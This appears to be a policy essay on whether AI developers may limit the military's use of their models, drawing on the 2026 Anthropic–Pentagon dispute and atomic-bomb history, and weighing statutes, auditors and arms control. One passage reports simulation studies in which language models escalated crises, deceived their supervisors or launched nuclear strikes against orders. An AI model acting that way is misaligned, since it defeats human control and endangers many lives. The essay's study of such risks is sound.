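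The third premise is that a company's limits can endanger soldiers. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that accepting "all lawful purposes" would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations" and possibly endangering troops. A company has to write its limits in advance and may not foresee a situation in which a commander needs its product. If a limit turns out to be a mistake, soldiers may die, while the people who wrote it face no danger. An unclear limit can also do harm if an officer hesitates over whether it applies. Stanciuc reports that the appeals court noted a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas.

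The court also cited Claude's refusals of some government requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, points out that Anthropic later resolved those problems. Parnell said the Pentagon had "no interest" in either use that Anthropic prohibited. If that is true, the two limits would have hindered soldiers little, although a government may reasonably want to keep options that it doesn't expect to need. A limit endangers soldiers most when it takes effect without warning during an operation, because commanders can plan around a clear limit that they know about well in advance.

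### The bomb company

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), asks the reader to imagine being Truman in mid-1945, with an invasion of Japan approaching. The firm invests in technology companies, so it is not a neutral judge of how the government should treat technology suppliers. In the essay's thought experiment, the atomic bomb belongs to McBombalds, a private company that sells fast food and weapons, and Oppenheimer runs it. He offers Truman a demonstration in an uninhabited place. He will also supply a bomb, but with a switch that disarms it over any population centre. The company keeps its own bombs and can turn the switch off.

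Most readers will probably feel Truman shouldn't accept this. The essay concludes that critics of the government must explain why somebody else deserves such power, which is a fair demand. But the story is alarming mainly because McBombalds is the only supplier and has an unrestricted arsenal of its own. The Pentagon had other suppliers in 2026. Anthropic does control its models more fully than its customers do, but dropping its two limits would not have changed that. A government that feared a private company with a decisive weapon would need to regulate the company or take the weapon over, because changing the terms of sale would leave the company just as powerful.

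### The case for limits

The people who build a technology often know how it fails before officials do, and they can warn about those failures without trying to command the military. In an email of 15 January, quoted by the California court, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the models reliable enough.

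Knowing how a technology fails is a weaker argument against mass surveillance, because the main danger there is that the technology will work. Amodei instead based his objection to surveillance on gaps in the law. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them for a whole population, which nobody had the staff to do in the past. The American Civil Liberties Union and another advocacy group likewise argued in a court brief that existing law does not adequately protect Americans from such surveillance (ACLU, 2026). The phrase "all lawful uses" gives people little protection if the law was written when the use was impractical.

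One objection is that legislators, not companies, should fill gaps in the law. In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger*, a member of Congress argues that decisions about the use of AI "cannot be left to tech companies alone", while also warning against governments that rush to militarise it. But a company that refuses to sell for a certain purpose is not making law, because its refusal covers only its own product and Congress can still authorise the government to get the work done elsewhere.

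Secrecy weakens the democratic argument more directly, since voters cannot punish officials for decisions they never hear about. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) disclaimed any authority on national policy, much as the Scientific Panel did five days later. But the committee thought it had a duty to speak, because its members were among the few citizens who knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They cited polls in which Americans disapproved of using poison gas even if it would help win the war sooner, and doubted that an informed public would support the first use of atomic bombs. The comparison was weak, because people had a particular horror of gas, which the committee itself thought partly irrational.

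Franck's committee was prepared to accept the bomb's use on Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved. It was asking for more democratic control, not for scientists to have the final say. A veto for scientists would have replaced one small group of secret decision-makers with another.

Governments do need some secrets. *Toward an Open Advisory System*, a chapter in Primack and von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent*, accepts that officials must withhold military information that would help an enemy. But it also cites a Pentagon task force's 1970 estimate that the government could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 per cent. If the estimate was right, much of what officials kept from voters would have been no use to an enemy.

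The remaining argument is from conscience, and it does not depend on the objector knowing more than anyone else. Rotblat left Los Alamos and Wiener refused to send his paper, but neither claimed the right to stop others from doing the work. Amodei also appealed to conscience, and he accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor. People can be mistaken about a war and still be entitled not to take part in it, although governments sometimes override that entitlement through conscription.

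Conscience is a less natural argument for a company, whose shareholders and staff may disagree with its chief executive. Anthropic told the California court that giving up its limits would undermine its founding purpose, which is probably the closest a company can come to an argument from conscience. But a company can refuse a customer without such an argument, and businesses do so for many reasons.

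### Four different claims

People who argue about a "veto" often run together four claims. The arguments above support them to very different degrees.

| Claim | What the developer may do | Arguments that support it | What the government can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to refuse work | Leave a project, or decline to sell | Conscience | Find someone else |
| A right to set sale terms | Offer a product for some uses and not others | Conscience, knowledge of failures, gaps in the law | Reject the terms and buy elsewhere |
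| A right to be heard | Advise officials, and warn Congress or the public as far as secrecy laws allow | Knowledge of failures, secrecy | Reject the advice |
| A right to block use after delivery | Disable the product, or approve each use | Knowledge of failures, but only in an emergency | Very little until it has a replacement |

A company should not be able to disable its product during a government operation. Doing so replaces an official's decision with the company's own, and soldiers who relied on the product may have no time to find another. The developer's conscience cannot justify this, because being free to refuse to help does not make someone free to stop others from acting.

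Few dispute that scientists and companies should be able to refuse government work and have their views heard. Even Thayer, who criticised the California ruling, grants that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business".

Scientists have disagreed more about how to use their right to be heard. The Federation of American Scientists newsletter *To Whom Are Public Interest Scientists Responsible?* (1976) describes two schools of thought. Some scientists believe their main duty is to the scientific community and that they should avoid public statements they cannot prove. Others believe it is to society and that they must sometimes speak without certainty, because any policy worth arguing about involves uncertain facts. The federation favoured the second view, but wanted scientists to state their assumptions and admit the weaknesses in their arguments. A scientist who follows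 this advice will be more useful to officials than one who claims to know what the country should do.

The 2026 dispute was about terms of sale. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael objected to terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". But restrictive terms in ordinary contracts also go beyond the law, since nobody needs a contract to forbid what is already illegal. Officials can use their authority to agree to a limit when they buy a product, or they can reject it and buy something else. In either case, the supplier has not overruled an elected government.

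Contract terms come closer to blocking use when the supplier has to interpret them during an operation. If officers had to phone the company for exceptions, as Michael said Anthropic had wanted, the company would be approving individual operations. It would not have that role if the contract set a fixed limit that officials could understand before signing.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails* reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, thought the dispute came down to a lack of trust on both sides. The four claims require different amounts of trust. Refusing work requires almost none, while sale terms require the supplier to trust officials whose work it cannot see. A right to block use after delivery would require commanders to trust the supplier with soldiers' lives.

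### Four hard cases

The case for blocking use is much stronger when an order is unlawful, because the official who gives it has no democratic authority to do so. If an engineer could stop a system from helping soldiers kill prisoners, he should. Most cases are less clear. Government lawyers will usually have approved the operation, and the company will know only some of the facts. In practice, a general right to block unlawful uses would be a right to block whatever the company's lawyers thought unlawful. In doubtful cases, refusing further work and alerting a court or Congress is therefore better than blocking use, though it may be too slow to help the victims.

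Judge Katsas suggested that Claude's unpredictability could justify excluding Anthropic. That unpredictability is also a good reason not to let a model choose targets alone, even where the law allows it.

The builder should tell officials how often the model fails and may refuse to sell it for that purpose. Whether the failures are acceptable is partly a military question. Suppose a model wrongly selects a civilian vehicle once in 100 strikes, while exhausted crews do so once in 50. Officials could reasonably prefer the model if the test conditions resembled the battlefield. They might also reject it because one error, copied across a thousand drones, could kill many people before anybody noticed. The builder has no special competence to make this choice. If it discovers a serious fault after delivery, it should warn the users at once, since they are better placed to know whether switching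 the system off would be more dangerous than leaving it on.

The argument from democratic authority fails under an authoritarian government, which voters cannot remove. The British scientist J. D. Bernal, a Marxist who admired the Soviet Union, thought scientists and the public should share responsibility for how science is used. The Federation of American Scientists noted that this was impossible in the Soviet Union, where the public had no say and scientists could not appeal to it. Scientists in such a country have a stronger case for withholding work, and even for secretly disabling a weapon, but they also face much worse punishment.

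Companies can refuse authoritarian customers at less risk. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Few American officials would complain that this usurped the Chinese government's authority. They evidently accept that a supplier may sometimes judge a government's aims, so the disagreement is about whether it may judge the aims of the United States government.

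Elected governments can also become less democratic. Mass surveillance can help officials find and intimidate opponents, making it harder for voters to remove those officials from office. A limit on domestic surveillance therefore protects the elections that give the government its claim to decide. A limit on autonomous weapons has a weaker connection to elections, so the case for it has to rest on concerns about the weapons' reliability.

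Anthropic, like most companies, probably has mixed motives for its limits. It may profit from a reputation for caution, which can attract customers and staff. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The same article reports the company's claim that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, so the limits may not have been profitable overall.

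A bad motive doesn't make a limit wrong. A model that is too unreliable to choose targets is still unreliable if the company gains by admitting it. A company also doesn't need a noble reason to turn down a contract. But officials should be more sceptical of its technical claims when it stands to gain from them, and should ask for evidence that other people can test. Motive matters most if the company can block use after delivery, because it could then present a demand for more money as a safety concern, and a commander in battle would have no time to check.

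## Which lessons carry over to AI companies, and what measures follow?

Developers can have a good reason to limit a technology's use and still have no way to enforce the limit, as the Chicago scientists found in 1945. AI companies have some means of enforcement that the physicists lacked, but they also face new difficulties.

| Feature | Bomb project | AI companies | AI developers' control, compared with the physicists' |
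|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owned the plants, the materials and the bombs | The company owns the model and its weights | More |
| Funding | Government money | Mostly investors and civilian customers | More |
| Number of suppliers | One national programme | Several companies with similar models | Less |
| Civilian use | Nothing ready to sell in 1945 | Most of the business | More over whether to sell, less over what a buyer does |
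| Ease of copying | A copier needed the design and enormous plants | A copier needs the weights and enough computers | Less |
| Continuing dependence on the developer | Low once the designs and plants worked | Higher, because the military wants each new model | More |
| Visibility of use | The whole world knew within a day | The company may never find out | Less |

AI companies can afford to refuse a government because they have other customers. Anthropic lost nearly all its military work in 2026 and still sold shares to the public that November. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had no customer but the government, which could easily pay for the project alone. By Ord's figures, the project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak in 1944, and its total cost equalled nine days of the country's war spending.

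If one AI company refuses the military's terms, the military can buy from another. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb*, a critique published by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Few companies make models as good as Claude, but the Pentagon needs only one that accepts its terms.

A model's weights are also much easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies collected about 10,000 typewritten pages on the atomic project, which may have saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The country still didn't test a bomb until 1949, partly because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals or downloads weights needs only computers to run them. Klyman and Piliero note that many models only one generation behind the best are free to download, so a military that loses its supplier can use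 one of those instead.

Civilian use gives AI companies their own income, but it makes military use harder to separate. Klyman and Piliero argue that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. They slightly overstate the contrast with AI, since France extracts plutonium for civilian reactors. Still, no comparable step separates peaceful AI from military AI, so a company can't withhold the military part of a general-purpose model and sell the rest.

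The difference in visibility mostly affects what developers can do after their technology is used. The physicists learned about Hiroshima too late to prevent it, but they could then campaign about it because the bombing was public knowledge. People who object to an AI model's use on a classified network may have no publicly known event to cite.

An AI company is freer to refuse than the physicists were, but its refusal is less likely to deprive the military of anything for long.

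### Is the bomb a useful comparison?

Ord draws warnings from the bomb's history but doesn't expect AI to follow the same course. He wrote in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war and that the new technologies were not weapons, so he hoped there would be no similar arms race. That hope looks weaker now that American forces have used Claude in a war. He was right to expect companies to play a larger part than they did in the 1940s.

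One of Ord's firmest lessons comes from Soviet spying. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he expects rivals to learn a key idea within roughly two months to two years. Developers who put off safety research until just before a breakthrough would therefore have almost no time to do it. Similarly, a company that waits until its model is indispensable before setting limits on its use may find that a rival has caught up.

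Vermeer thinks parts of nuclear governance may suit AI if it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If the risks turn out to be small, he would leave most decisions to private bodies, as the American government did with the Internet. He also finds that governance depends on developers and officials agreeing about norms. Encryption policy worked for a while after 1979, when the National Security Agency and academics agreed on limited reviews of research, and it broke down as that agreement faded. There is little such agreement on military AI, where Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on whether a supplier may set any limits.

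Vermeer's treatment of genetic engineering is less convincing. He classifies it as having no dual use, based on policy at the time of the Asilomar conference, but the Soviet Union was already planning to use it in weapons.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that writers use the comparison in three ways that don't require the technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures, and cite bold proposals from the 1940s to make bold proposals for AI seem less absurd. Klyman and Piliero, whom she cites among the critics, think the differences matter more than the similarities and that copying nuclear policy would fail. Hatz answers that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Klyman and Piliero mainly object to copying old policies, so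 they and Hatz, who mainly defends studying them, can both be right.

They disagree more about computer chips. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, so several writers in Hatz's review want governments to control chips much as they control uranium. One of them, Mauricio Baker, argued in 2023 that this could make AI treaties about as easy to verify as some nuclear ones. Klyman and Piliero agree that controlling chips could limit who builds the best models, but they think it would be "next to impossible" to prevent misuse once a model exists.

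Most of this literature is about who can build dangerous AI. Much less of it is about what a government does with a model it already has. Hatz also left out works that only argued for extending existing agreements to AI weapons or military decision-making. Of the four, Ord looks most closely at developers who tried to influence their own government. He concludes that the atomic scientists had foresight and some notable successes, but did not obviously do good overall.

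### When each measure has to be in place

Some limits on military use work only while the company still has something to withhold, so they have to be in place before it hands over the model. Others bind the government itself and can work no matter who holds the model.

| Measure | Historical counterpart | Does it have to precede transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms among suppliers | The biologists' moratorium of 1974 | Yes, except for terms on later models |
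| Models kept on company servers | Civilian custody of bomb cores after 1947 | Yes, because it works by postponing transfer |
| Independent auditors | American seismologists at the Soviet test site in 1986 | The right of access does, but the audits can continue afterwards |
| Limits in statute | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | No |
| Researcher-led arms control | The Geneva experts of 1958 and the Pugwash conferences | No, though the tools take years to develop |
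| International agreement with verification | The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 | No |

### Common terms for all suppliers

The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted the leading companies to refuse the same uses together. Developers have occasionally done something similar. The biologists all observed their moratorium. Vermeer describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force, a private body that sets technical standards, refused an American government request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier, on the grounds that the change would harm security and privacy. But neither group was competing for a government contract. The biologists were restricting their own experiments, and the engineers were refusing to alter a shared standard.

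AI companies that compete with each other may break the law if they agree to limit how their technology is used. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics barred members from competing on price, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1990 the Court ruled against private lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more.

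AI companies could reply that they were not asking for more money. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, partly because the boycotters wanted political change rather than a commercial advantage. But the boycotters were customers and citizens, while the AI companies would be competitors agreeing on terms of sale. A court's ruling would be hard to predict. The Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, is also part of the same administration as the Pentagon.

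Antitrust law still lets companies adopt identical terms if each decides independently, and it generally protects competitors who lobby together for legislation. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims, but the Pentagon would be very unlikely to approve an agreement directed against itself.

Other obstacles to common terms may be larger than antitrust law. Google, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted some version of "all lawful uses" by the spring of 2026. After the September ruling by the appeals court in Washington, a company that joined a collective refusal could also be excluded as a supply chain risk. Companies could have set common terms more easily in 2024, when few military users depended on their models and no supplier had yet agreed to "all lawful uses".

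### Keeping models on company servers

If a company runs the model itself, the military never gets a copy it can use on its own, so the company has not fully handed over the technology. OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon was supposed to work this way.

Civilian custody of bomb cores is a discouraging precedent, because presidents gradually gave way to the armed forces' argument that they might not get the cores in time. Commanders can make the same argument about AI that runs on a company's distant server, and they can add that an enemy might cut the connection. If a government agency found it hard to keep the cores from the military, a private company will find it harder to keep control of its AI.

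A lock may be more acceptable than a remote server. During the Cold War the United States fitted nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent arming without a code. Officials hold the codes, so the locks don't let the manufacturer veto a weapon's use. Klyman and Piliero report that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, and that Jason Matheny, a former White House official, wants an equivalent for AI.

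A similar lock could require an authorised officer to approve each use of a targeting model, even on a classified network. This would address the military's complaint about depending on a supplier. But permissive action links only stop unauthorised people and don't restrain a president who has the codes. A lock on an AI model would likewise leave senior officials free to use it. It would also do little to prevent mass surveillance, because each request can look like ordinary analysis.

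### Independent auditors

Auditors could check a model before delivery, which is the more familiar task, and then check how the military uses it. Hatz describes proposals in which private auditors would examine a company's management and security under public supervision, while public bodies would test the most dangerous capabilities themselves. Klyman and Piliero want companies to assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before release, as laboratories do for dangerous biological research. Officials could use such tests to learn how often a model picks the wrong target, instead of relying on the supplier's word.

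Auditing the military's use of AI would require people with security clearances who could read its records and report to Congress. The Pentagon would not have to trust the company with secret operations, but it would have to let the auditors in. Gorbachev let American seismologists check in 1986 that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear tests, because he wanted the world to believe him. An agency that sees outside limits as a threat to its operations has little reason to be as open, unless Congress orders it to.

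The voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 includes an external auditor. According to the Associated Press, it also covers internal controls and a board committee. These provisions concern how the companies run themselves, and nobody can enforce them in court. They do not restrict what the Pentagon may do with a model. An auditor could report that a company had tested its product badly, but would have no obvious right to inspect a military network.

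The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 does not restrict military use either, since a letter cannot bind the Pentagon. Even if the development of new models slowed, the military could still use the ones it already has.

### Limits written into law

A statute binds the Pentagon whichever company supplies the model, so the Pentagon can't avoid the limit by switching suppliers. It also addresses the objection that unelected executives should not decide what the armed forces do, because Congress would set the limit. If a company has already agreed to "all lawful uses" and Congress makes one of those uses unlawful, the contract no longer permits it.

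Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026, less than three weeks after Hegseth announced that he was excluding Anthropic. According to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), the bill would keep AI from launching or detonating nuclear weapons, prohibit domestic mass surveillance with AI, and require a human to authorise lethal strikes by autonomous weapons. The provisions on surveillance and autonomous weapons are close to Anthropic's red lines. In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed a broader bill that would also forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

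The more important text is in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes in some form. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft includes rules based largely on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted them. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin called this "a real sign that people know we need some left and right limits".

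The committee's draft would

- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon;
- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, with ways for operators to supervise a system, take manual control or shut it down;
- make the military keep records of how systems select targets;
- write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law;
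- set up a register of failures and near misses.

The draft gives Anthropic less than it asked for on both of the company's red lines. It allows lethal autonomous weapons and encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Arms Control Association adds that its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. Its only absolute ban is on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which hardly any general wants to do. In earlier arms control, too, governments most readily accepted limits that required them to give up little.

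The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from a Pentagon directive and has never had a clear definition. The new text would help by listing what operators must be able to do, but the Pentagon would still judge whether its own systems complied. Its testing office would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. An expert quoted by Responsible Statecraft called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit military uses of AI. Even Slotkin's stricter bill would let the Defense Secretary waive its rule on autonomous weapons in writing, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Only the Secretary could sign the waiver, so one named person would at least be responsible for it.

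None of these limits was law by late July. The Senate committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. But on 14 July Democrats blocked debate in the full Senate because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that this version includes a programme for reporting AI failures and security flaws. The earlier committee draft would also have sped up the approval of new models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Both chambers would have to agree on a single text before sending it to the President, so negotiators could still drop the Senate's limits.

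By passing a law against mass surveillance and autonomous killing, Congress would at least hold the Pentagon to what it says it already does. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* recounts that when Anthropic objected to both uses, the Pentagon answered that its own guidelines ruled them out. If so, the main thing the Pentagon would lose under such a law is the freedom to change its guidelines later, which officials who resist the law presumably value.

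Anthropic's refusal may have helped these bills along, which would be a larger effect than anything it achieved by contract. The evidence is only suggestive, and members of both parties had already tried in 2023 to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed atomic bombs in civilian custody but let presidents end that custody without changing the law. To avoid this weakness, a statute on AI would need to name the forbidden uses and leave officials less room to waive the rules.

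### Arms control led by researchers

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, argue that diplomats cannot write enforceable agreements on military AI until researchers can tell them what to measure. No instrument can yet show that an AI model will behave safely in a war. Nuclear weapons inspectors, by contrast, had physical evidence. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

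Fujimoto and Benz cite two sets of experiments to show why this matters. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival countries in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful choices were more common. The following year Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models. Some deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

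Fujimoto and Benz infer that no realistic agreement could be enforced between countries using such models to make decisions, because neither could be sure what its own model would do. That goes too far, since the experiments put general-purpose models in charge of imaginary countries, and a government could keep a treaty by not using models to make such decisions. The experiments are still a good reason to want better tests before any government uses models this way.

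They propose research into ways for inspectors to examine a model's weights, training data or logs without learning other secrets. They also want to measure how much computing power military AI uses. They hypothesize that computing power is more closely correlated with particular dangers in military AI than in civilian AI. If so, countries could agree to limit it and monitor compliance. They propose to test this hypothesis, and there is reason to doubt it. A small model that picks targets for a cheap drone may be more dangerous than a large one that drafts reports.

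Scientists did comparable work at Geneva in 1958 and at the Pugwash meetings. Researchers can contribute in this way without owning a model or keeping it from the military, so they can still have influence after the military has it. But the Geneva experts met because governments had sent them, and the leaders still had to want a test ban.

Fujimoto and Benz concede much of this. They acknowledge that a country may expose its weaknesses by opening its systems to inspection, and that negotiators never managed to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to inspect, because software is intangible and civilian and military versions look alike. They reply that these difficulties make the risks more urgent. That is a good reason to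 do the research, but it doesn't make governments more likely to use the results.

### International agreement

Countries may accept limits more readily if their rivals accept them too. The Joint Chiefs opposed giving up the hydrogen bomb in 1949 because they thought American restraint would not stop anyone else, and officials make similar arguments about China and AI. An agreement could address this concern if each country could check that the other was complying.

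Klyman and Piliero argue that governments cannot contain the technology, so they should restrict behaviour instead. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships. Neither gave up any ships, and the rules still applied when the ships changed. Klyman and Piliero suggest that countries could similarly warn each other about dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They also point to the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids countries to station nuclear weapons in space and makes them responsible for what their companies do there.

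Fujimoto and Benz suggest a rule that rivals might both want, in which each insists that the other keep humans in control of its weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, which sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered in the satellites. Americans had good reason to be glad that a Soviet officer was there to question the warning.

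Checking such a rule would be difficult. The proposed chip counts and data centre inspections would show whether a country could train a powerful model, but very little about whether an officer had reviewed a target before a drone fired. A country could also install software that requires human approval before firing, show it to inspectors, and remove it the next day. Hatz cites work by Alan Hickey, who argues that designers should make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart. That might be possible for a weapon with a physical control that an operator has to use, but it is much less promising for a general-purpose model.

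Where verification fails, countries can start with confidence-building measures, in which governments share information without agreeing to limits. Fujimoto and Benz favour these measures and think it may be too early for full arms control. The measures could prevent governments from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they would not stop a government from doing what it openly intends to do.

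The terms also have to look fair to the weaker party. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The treaty against spreading nuclear weapons succeeded later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. China would probably react similarly to an American proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead.

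International agreement would help least with Anthropic's other red line, against domestic surveillance. Foreign governments have little reason to bargain over whether the Pentagon spies on Americans, and foreign inspectors are unlikely to see the records, so that limit depends on Congress and the courts.
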